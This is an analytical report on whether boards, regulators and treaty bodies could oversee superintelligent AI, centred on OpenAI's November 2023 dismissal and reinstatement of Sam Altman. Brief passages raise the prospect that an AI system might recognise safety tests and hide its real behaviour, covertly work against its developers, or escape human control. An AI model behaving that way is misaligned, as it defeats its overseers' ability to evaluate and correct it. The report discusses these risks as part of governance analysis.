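# Are human institutions ready to oversee superintelligent AI? The evidence from leadership conflicts at frontier laboratories

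## Superintelligence, frontier laboratories and what an overseer must be able to do

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that clearly surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. They are called frontier laboratories because they train the most capable general AI models of the day, though they are also businesses with customers and investors. Several of their leaders have warned that the technology could escape human control, and some have set up unusual boards and trusts to guard against that. This report asks whether these institutions, or the courts, regulators and treaty agencies outside the companies, are fit for the job. An institution here means a standing body or set of rules that outlasts the people who staff it and can bind others.

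### How high the bar is

The most familiar definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. In its reference entry *hyper intelligence*, the engineers' association IEEE paraphrases him as saying that a superintelligent system far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. This excludes a chess program, which beats everyone at one thing. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft's head of AI, Suleyman (2025), draws the usual line between superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence goes far beyond it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, instead uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person working remotely can do,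 including giving instructions to other people.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a much higher threshold for superintelligence. It defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must finish perhaps ten times sooner. A system that matched experts on every task but did not surpass them would fall between the two definitions.

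The choice of definition changes how hard oversight looks. An AI that beats every individual might still know less than a regulator with several hundred specialists. An AI that meets the Google DeepMind test has outperformed groups the size of a research field or a large corporation, and any overseer is also a group of people. If it worked ten times as fast as such a group, it would do two and a half years of the group's work in the three months between quarterly board meetings. Operators can also run as many exact copies of the software, memory included, as their computers allow. Still, Genewein and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence. The definition does not rule out oversight. A system far more capable than its overseers would still need chips, electricity and somebody willing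 to run it, at least at first.

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House executive order of 29 September, requires United States agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. A United States government page about "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about an AI system as ordinary as a spam filter.

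### Why the builders call it dangerous

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named two dangers: humans could lose control of AI, and AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It need not involve a revolt. In a podcast interview quoted in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman said people might "intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control of the future".

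The remedies for these two dangers conflict. An overseer able to halt any laboratory in the world would help prevent loss of control, but whoever ran it would hold the kind of power Altman also warns about. Altman told the podcast that he would rather see several AI efforts compete. Competition spreads power, but it also penalises any company that slows down for safety while its rivals carry on. He calls the way between the dangers a "narrow middle path".

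In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

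### The four parts of oversight

An overseer must be able to learn what a developer and its systems are doing, judge it, order a stop or a change, and make the order hold. A bank supervisor who closes a failing bank does all of this. Examiners have a legal right to read the loan books, including records the managers would prefer to withhold. They estimate the losses and compare them with the bank's capital, which must meet a fixed minimum. The supervisor then withdraws the licence and names a receiver, who takes over the offices, computers and accounts. The managers may sue, but they no longer control the bank. Because a deposit insurer repays most customers, few of them have a reason to demand that the supervisor back down.

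An overseer can easily have some of these powers and lack the rest. If managers show an auditor false books, she never learns what is going on. A trainee bank examiner may have every figure in front of her and not see that the loans are bad. A restaurant inspector may be able to enter the kitchen and publish a grade, but not order the restaurant to close. And a judge may forbid a strike but be unable to stop the whole workforce from walking out the next morning.

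That last case depends on the difference between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, such as a board's right to dismiss a chief executive. Real authority is the ability to make the decision take effect despite opposition. The bank supervisor has both, because courts, police and an insurance fund back the order.

Frontier laboratories are harder to oversee than banks. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It adds that the company often makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, so even a well-informed competitor lacks information an overseer would need. Judging a laboratory is no easier, because AI has no settled equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. OpenAI suggests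 using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, but concedes that applying any shared standard will take some judgment. An order to halt work at one company achieves little if its engineers can take the same work to a rival. Unlike a bank supervisor, an overseer of superintelligence would also have to enforce the order against the system itself.

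### The legal forms

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors have a duty of care, to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Courts seldom second-guess decisions made in good faith and on reasonable information. A board may therefore hold back a risky product if it can connect the delay to the company's long-term interest, but shareholders who dislike the delay can elect other directors.

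A non-profit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve the purpose in its charter, they often choose their own successors, and the state's attorney general can go to court if they misuse the assets. A non-profit may also control a business, in which case the non-profit's directors can, in principle, put the mission ahead of profit. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a non-profit that appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. The practical difficulty is raising money, because training frontier models costs billions of dollars and most people who can supply that much expect a return.

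A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. These duties allow directors to be cautious but put little pressure on them to be. Directors need only weigh the interests, so a board that considers the public purpose carefully and then takes the more profitable course has probably complied. If directors fail to weigh them, Delaware allows only shareholders with a large enough stake, normally 2 percent, to sue, and not members of the public.

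Shares with special voting rights separate control from ownership. Suppose a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of his shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. The founder then has 100 votes against 90, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him even if they all vote together. A special class of shares can also let people with no financial interest in the company elect directors. Anthropic used such a class for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint a majority of the company's directors.

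### Who could do the overseeing

The layers of oversight range from a developer's own managers, who are closest to it, to treaty agencies, which are the most distant. Each layer in between has some power over the company and a characteristic weakness.

| Layer | Its hold on a developer | Its usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Knows the most and can halt a training run or a release at once | Also answers for growth and revenue |
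| Board of directors | Can dismiss the chief executive and refuse a release | Learns mainly what management reports |
| Non-profit parent or trust | Can appoint or remove directors | Stands a further step from the facts |
| Staff | See problems early; can refuse, resign or speak out | Have no legal right to decide, and often own shares |
| Investors | Can withhold money and use their votes | Profit from speed |
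| Courts and attorneys general | Can enforce charters and charity law, and compel evidence | Need a legal claim, and often arrive after the event |
| Legislatures and regulators | Can make binding rules, inspect, fine and forbid | Move slowly and compete with the laboratories for experts |
| International bodies | Can inspect across borders | Depend on the consent of states |

The overseers on this list who know more about the models are less independent, because the people closest to the models have the most to lose from a halt. A regulator or a treaty agency has less at stake, but it also has less information unless somebody gives it access.

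Adding layers inside a company does not by itself close that gap. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four levels: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they reveal. More people should then learn about problems and judge them, but the company's own directors keep the power to order a stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, and that a company that ignored its auditor would be breaking a voluntary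 commitment but not the law.

### What OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023

On 22 May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, outlined something more ambitious in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post of a few hundred words. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

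Their plan began with coordination among the leading developers, either through a joint project set up by major governments or through an agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The next step was an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. For every project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, the authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this regime voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. The plan also depended on a technical method for making superintelligence safe, which the three founders called an open research question. They wanted no licences or audits for models well below the threshold.

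Such an authority would gather information, judge it and give orders. The founders did not explain how it would enforce those orders against a company or a state that refused them. They held that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits within which AI systems operate, but admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". Around the same time, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*, Brockman told an audience in San Francisco that OpenAI was looking to Wikipedia for inspiration. Wikipedia's editors are good at settling disputes over text, which is very different from stopping a company.

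The founders said they meant to go ahead before anyone had an answer because they expected enormous benefits and believed that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. The people they thanked included Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI. Six months later, the company's board, which included Toner and all three founders, dismissed Altman.

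Altman and Brockman returned to the subject in the November 2026 essay. The 2023 post had floated a limit on how much capability could grow each year. OpenAI now proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, to be loosened as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. In the accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The essay leaves the limit for "society" to decide and doesn't name a body that would set it or enforce it on laboratories.

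## The argument from laboratory conflicts to human unreadiness

OpenAI's essay leaves it to society to limit superintelligence, which assumes that society has institutions able to do so. Those who argue that it has none often cite conflicts inside the frontier laboratories, especially the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, which was reversed within a week. Several board members took the danger seriously, and the board had the legal right to act. They reason that if such a board could not enforce its decision, legislatures and treaty agencies are unlikely to succeed with something much harder to control.

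Most writers give only part of this argument. In full it has five premises:

1. Laboratory boards were built for this task.
2. Their power failed when used.
3. The causes are general.
4. Public bodies share them.
5. Superintelligence is harder to oversee than company leaders.

People who accept some or all of this argument draw different conclusions from it. The narrow conclusion, that laboratories cannot govern themselves, needs only the first three premises. The middle conclusion, that no existing institution is ready, needs all five. The broad conclusion, that superintelligence should not be built yet, does not follow even from all five, because they do not establish whether waiting would turn out better than going ahead.

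### What each premise needs

The failure at OpenAI counts against human institutions only if its board was a serious attempt to keep the company safe, and for the most part it was. *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) describes a non-profit board controlling a commercial subsidiary that had a legal duty to pursue the mission of safe AGI and a cap on investors' returns. The board acknowledged that destroying the company might be consistent with the mission, and Altman himself said it was important that the board could fire him. The premise fits some other developers badly. Meta and Microsoft are ordinary listed companies whose shareholders did not elect directors to guard against superintelligence.

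Whether the board's power failed depends on why the board used it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who took over after Altman's return, cited an outside law firm's review of 30,000 documents. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024) reports that the review found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of that week, also wrote that no specific disagreement on safety caused the dismissal, according to Imperial College London's *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. On this account, the dismissal tested whether the board could remove a chief executive whose word it no longer trusted, not whether it could stop a dangerous model. Its failure to remove him still supports the premise, because directors who rely mainly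 on management's reports cannot oversee much if they cannot replace a manager they disbelieve.

The causes are general only if they would also defeat boards with different members. Wade and Bach (2023), professors at the business school IMD, accuse the directors of bungling and of "desperate amateurishness", faults that a better-prepared board might avoid. But they also blame the enormous profits that await whoever gets to market first, which would tempt any board. In written testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee, Toner (2024) listed more pressures, drawing on her time as an OpenAI director. Laboratories must raise billions of dollars for chips and data centres, beat their competitors to market and attract engineers who want to work wherever the most exciting research is. In some companies, she said, the launch date determines how much safety work is done beforehand. These pressures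 do not depend on who sits on the board, so the premise that the causes are general is plausible, though it rests on very few cases.

The argument's weakest premise is that public bodies share these causes. OpenAI's directors lost because most of the staff threatened to leave and a large investor offered to hire them. A regulator does not need the goodwill of a company's staff, and an engineer who moves to a competitor in the same country remains under the same law. Public bodies have failings of their own, such as slowness and fear of falling behind other states, but these are different causes, and the OpenAI dispute provides no evidence about them.

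Company directors and governments share the weakness of depending on the industry for knowledge. In April 2024 the United States Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member board to advise it on safe AI in critical infrastructure. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) notes that the advisory board's members included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet. But that board could only advise, so it provides little evidence about a regulator with legal powers.

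The last premise is that superintelligence is harder to oversee than company leaders. But a chief executive has protections that software lacks, including lawyers, shares, friends among the investors and employees who will walk out for him. A board also cannot make a thousand copies of him and test how each behaves when it believes nobody is watching, while engineers can do something like that with a model. The premise therefore holds only if such tests stop working as systems become more capable, for instance because a system recognises the test and hides what it would otherwise do. Toner told the Senate that current safety methods were "bandaids" and unlikely to hold up as systems get smarter. If she is right, the premise holds, but the evidence for it comes from computer science rather than from what happened in OpenAI's boardroom.

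### Laboratories cannot govern themselves

Most commentary from November 2023 stops at the narrow conclusion. Lostri and colleagues called the hope of meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera". They compared it with cybersecurity, where the United States government relied for decades on voluntary frameworks while companies kept shipping insecure products. They argued that if society wants to slow AI down, government will have to do it, but they declined to say whether society should want that.

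Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) was published four days after the dismissal, before the outcome was known. It mainly objects that a "tiny cadre" of technology leaders, companies and venture capitalists makes the decisions while public oversight lags behind. It also allows that personal rivalries or a threatened share sale might explain the whole episode. Scientific American's opinion article *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* includes no such caveat and treats the episode as a simple victory of investors' money over a non-profit.

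In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, took the same position in The Economist. They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, but now wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as Business Insider reports. They wanted governments to regulate at once and to write the rules independently of the leading companies, which might otherwise obtain rules that protect them from smaller competitors.

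The practical advice that follows is to regulate the companies. Toner asked Congress for what she called light-touch measures. Developers would have to disclose their safety tests, their internal use of new models and any serious incidents, and a federal authority would license outside auditors. She also wanted clearer liability, legal protection for employees who raise safety concerns, and more technical staff in government. According to an article in Fortune (2026), independent verification would also help insurers, who have no trusted outside basis for pricing a catastrophic risk. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru puts more weight on existing law. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she argued for holding companies liable under current statutes and accused them of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to the industry's advantage.

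On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged the terms weaker than Altman's earlier pledge of access comparable to employees'. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Supporters of the narrow conclusion see this as progress with a familiar flaw, because OpenAI agreed to the arrangement voluntarily and no law stops it from ending it.

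Toner said on The Verge's podcast Decoder, the day after the November 2026 midterm elections, that she would of course vote to dismiss Altman again, according to the news site Infobae. Asked whether he was trustworthy, she replied that if our hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy, we are in pretty bad shape. She wants structures that involve more people and more points of view. Altman has said something similar about himself. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, recalls that Altman answered "You shouldn't" when a Bloomberg reporter asked why people should trust him with so much power.

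Toner lost the best-known of these conflicts as a director of OpenAI, but she has not despaired of government and is far from concluding that no institution can cope. In the same interview, she said that congressional advisers know more about AI than people give them credit for, and that the industry's spending against candidates who favoured regulation had not worked very well. She also thinks that parts of the AI safety community underrate society's ability to adapt. She noted that hundreds of thousands of people in the United States have training relevant to making biological weapons, yet there are not many attacks.

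### No existing institution is ready

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to the middle conclusion but does not quite assert it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks of "powerful AI", he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield such power. He still expects humanity to overcome the risks, and he proposes starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules once there is evidence to base them on.

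In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Shakeel Hashim objects that the timetable is impossible. When Amodei published the essay, he put powerful AI one or two years away. Yet almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the passage of SB 53, California's fairly mild transparency law, in September 2025. Hashim asks why anyone should expect stricter rules in under a year. This delay is direct evidence about public bodies and makes a better case for unreadiness than an inference from company boards. He proposes that Anthropic press for stronger regulation now.

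*The AI power paradox*, an essay on the website of Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, similarly argues that AI is too complex and moves too fast for governments to make relevant rules at a reasonable pace, and that if they do not catch up soon, they may never do so. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed *We Must Act Now*, a four-sentence statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and published on 13 July 2026. Ojha, in *Please Look Up*, sums up that week's warnings, including this one, as technology moving faster than the institutions meant to manage its consequences. This is milder than the middle conclusion, because institutions that lag may still catch up.

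Whether institutions are ready depends on when superintelligence arrives, because they must be able to oversee a capability by the time it exists. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on how fast AI was accelerating AI research. Zvi writes in *AI #194* that, after the report, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took 2027 as his baseline for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Zvi thinks that many people overreacted to the report, and he advises readers to prepare as well for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal. If superintelligence arrives within a year, institutions will almost certainly not be ready, since hardly any legislature could pass a law, hire inspectors and train them in time. If it takes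 fifteen years, the state of today's institutions is much weaker evidence of whether they will be ready.

The middle conclusion comes with advice to slow down until institutions catch up, as OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would do, with society loosening them over time. Some supporters of regulation consider this conclusion defeatist. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* agrees that we cannot trust one self-interested company, or a hand-picked group of them, to get AI right. But it rejects the claim that AI is too complex or too powerful to govern, and treats it as at best a poor excuse for the industry's broken incentives.

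### Do not build it yet

The best-known supporters of the broad conclusion are the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. Their reasons only partly match the argument from laboratory conflicts. Their conditions for lifting a prohibition are scientific agreement on safety and strong public support, and neither mentions institutions. Someone who trusts every board and regulator could still sign if they believe that nobody yet knows how to control the technology.

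Transformer reports that Lord Hunt and others asked during a debate in Britain's House of Lords whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. In the United States, the campaigners Brendan and Randan Steinhauser are trying to build support among Republicans, parents and religious leaders. They defend modest bills and local protests as steps towards regulating superintelligence. Shapira, who interviewed them in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, doubted that these steps would lead to action quickly enough.

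Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model far more capable than its last one, and an outside auditor has approved its safety plan. Someone who accepts only the narrow conclusion could let the training begin, provided the auditor was independent and the audit had some legal force. Someone who accepts the middle conclusion would delay the training until there was a public body that could stop it if the auditor was wrong. Someone who accepts the broad conclusion would refuse any training run likely to produce superintelligence, audited or not, until the conditions for lifting the prohibition were met.

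### Compared with what?

The main general reply to the argument is that an institution can be unready and still be the best one available. This reply is strongest against the advice to wait, because if a careful developer stops, a careless one or a rival state may take the lead. Randan Steinhauser told Shapira that she often hears from Republicans that if America does not do it, China will. Baroness Lloyd, the British minister who answered Lord Hunt, said that being a global leader in developing and deploying AI would keep the United Kingdom safest. Altman adds that waiting would mean forgoing benefits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that he told Politico these benefits justify accepting some harm.

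The events of November 2023 give the reply some support. Lostri and colleagues point out that the board's dismissal of Altman nearly sent him to Microsoft, where he would have had ample resources and fewer checks than at OpenAI. Wade and Bach expected the failed dismissal to speed up development and make it harder for anyone worried about safety to be heard.

The strength of the reply depends on how close the rival is. Let *p* be the chance that the careful developer reaches superintelligence first, *a* the chance that it then loses control, and *b* the chance that the rival would lose control if it came first. The overall risk of losing control is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

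| Case | *p* | *a* | *b* | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody delays | 80% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Careful developer delays alone, rival close behind | 40% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Careful developer delays alone, rival far behind | 75% | 5% | 30% | about 11% |
| Both delay | 80% | 5% | 25% | 9% |

Delaying alone makes matters worse when a rival is close behind, as the reply predicts, but it helps when the rival is far behind. In this example the best outcome comes when both delay, so the usual answer to the reply is that the danger from a competitor is a reason to seek an agreement with that competitor rather than to hurry. One laboratory's haste can also lead others to hurry. Lostri and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT quickly partly because it feared that Anthropic, a company founded by people who wanted more caution, was building a chatbot.

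Toner has disputed the claim about China for years. In her 2024 testimony, she judged Chinese developers "far from being poised to overtake the United States" and added that well-aimed regulation need not slow American innovation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she dismissed the claim that China would supply the United Arab Emirates with advanced chips if America refused, agreeing with her host that China could not make them. Her 2024 assessment may no longer hold, so anyone relying on the third row of the table needs a current estimate of the gap between Chinese and American developers.

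She also makes an argument that does not depend on the gap. At a later Senate hearing, she said, "The winner of any AI race between the US and China is the AI" (quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). If whoever builds superintelligence first is likely to lose control of it, coming first is worth little. But if a careful developer could probably keep control and a careless one could not, it matters a great deal who gets there first. People who disagree about racing often disagree about whether a careful developer could keep control, a technical question that studies of boards or governments cannot settle.

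The reply does not refute the narrow and middle conclusions, since the best available institution may still be unable to do the job. It works against the broad conclusion only when one country or company would have to stop alone. It does not apply to a joint halt, but that would need somebody to verify that everyone has stopped, and if the middle conclusion is right, no such body is ready. This is a serious difficulty, though perhaps a smaller one than overseeing a superintelligence, because inspectors would be looking for large data centres and would not have to judge the work of a system cleverer than themselves. Zvi, in *AI #195*, advises people to ask first whether they would want a pause if they could have one, and only then how to arrange it. Lord Hunt and the minister did not separate these questions in the House of Lords. Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium, and the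 minister answered with the advantages of British leadership, without addressing what Britain should do if other countries agreed to stop as well.

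## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

Five days at OpenAI are the main evidence for two premises, that laboratory boards were built to oversee superintelligent AI and that their power failed when they used it. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

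The first commentators had little evidence beyond a short statement and some leaks. The record has grown since, mostly because of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Musk lost in May 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports, but the case required directors and executives to testify under oath. Their answers need careful reading, because Musk's lawyers were trying to show that Altman was dishonest and OpenAI's lawyers were trying to show that the directors had been careless.

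### A board with a duty to humanity

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023 and six by November. Three ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Dismissing the chief executive took a majority, so the three outsiders needed the vote of at least one insider.

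When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the board as the governing body for all of the company's activities and said that its independent members held no equity. It said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to preserve the principles of its charter. In that 2018 charter, OpenAI declares that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity.

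Nobody seriously disputes that the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit's board should choose and assess the chief executive and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, but the law firm WilmerHale, working for the board that later endorsed Altman's return, also concluded that the dismissal fell within the directors' broad discretion.

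The directors were less able to find things out. In recorded testimony, McCauley said that when she joined in 2018 she believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the structure depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed, and by 2023 she had real doubts about what the chief executive was telling it. In an October 2025 deposition, partly available online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled that McCauley came to the offices about as often as the board met and that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. He also called the board inexperienced in board matters.

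The first premise is therefore right about the directors' purpose and incentives. Its claim that they were equipped for oversight is doubtful, because they had no dependable way of hearing bad news, even though they had the power to act on it.

### How the directors built their case

Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified that this was not feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman, but that it became feasible after several directors left. Toner told the court that the decision started when Sutskever confided some of his concerns to her, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She attributed it to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause.

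In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. He thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

The outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. It opened by charging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever sent it by a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

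Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In recorded testimony, she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In her most concrete example, she said Altman told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board. When she asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, his account did not match Altman's, as Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports.

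Sutskever put the episode in his memo without checking it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board, he did not know. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he said it had not occurred to him to speak to the other colleagues the lawyer listed from the memo. Nothing he had found out since had changed his view, though he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

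The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with the sworn testimony of four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he disagreed. He conceded "misunderstandings" but denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The testimony is weaker evidence than the number of witnesses suggests, because Toner and McCauley learned much of what they knew from Sutskever, who had learned much of it from Murati. But some of the testimony did not come through this chain. Murati described conversations of her own, Sutskever said that Altman told him and a fellow researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run, and McCauley recalled repeated crises and complaints from senior leaders.

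In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also obtained Sutskever's memos and over 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. The reporters called the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

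Amodei left OpenAI about three years before the dismissal, so his notes cannot be based on Murati's screenshots, and they give some independent support to the claim of a pattern. But Amodei is not a neutral source. He runs OpenAI's closest competitor, and Sutskever testified that Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, conditions that Sutskever thought unfair.

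### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and that this hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities. It gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose his position as chair but keep his job, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three more people left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, yet Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and speaking of "an evil coup".

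By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house the departing team, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. According to Sutskever, the directors discussed a proposal that day or the next for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the idea, but recalled that the other directors, especially Toner, were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

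At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The directors had appointed their main source of evidence as interim chief, and she talked to Altman about his possible return while privately supporting his removal, according to the news summary *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. When Altman texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

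Good Morning America reports that by Monday Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI department there. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed. Sutskever signed too, and later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

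The signatories also had money at stake. OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares to outside investors in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the investors were unlikely to pay that price if the researchers left. No one can say how many people signed for this reason. Sutskever, who also held a stake, testified that he was not worried about losing it.

On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him, with Taylor as chair. Altman did not regain a seat until March 2024.

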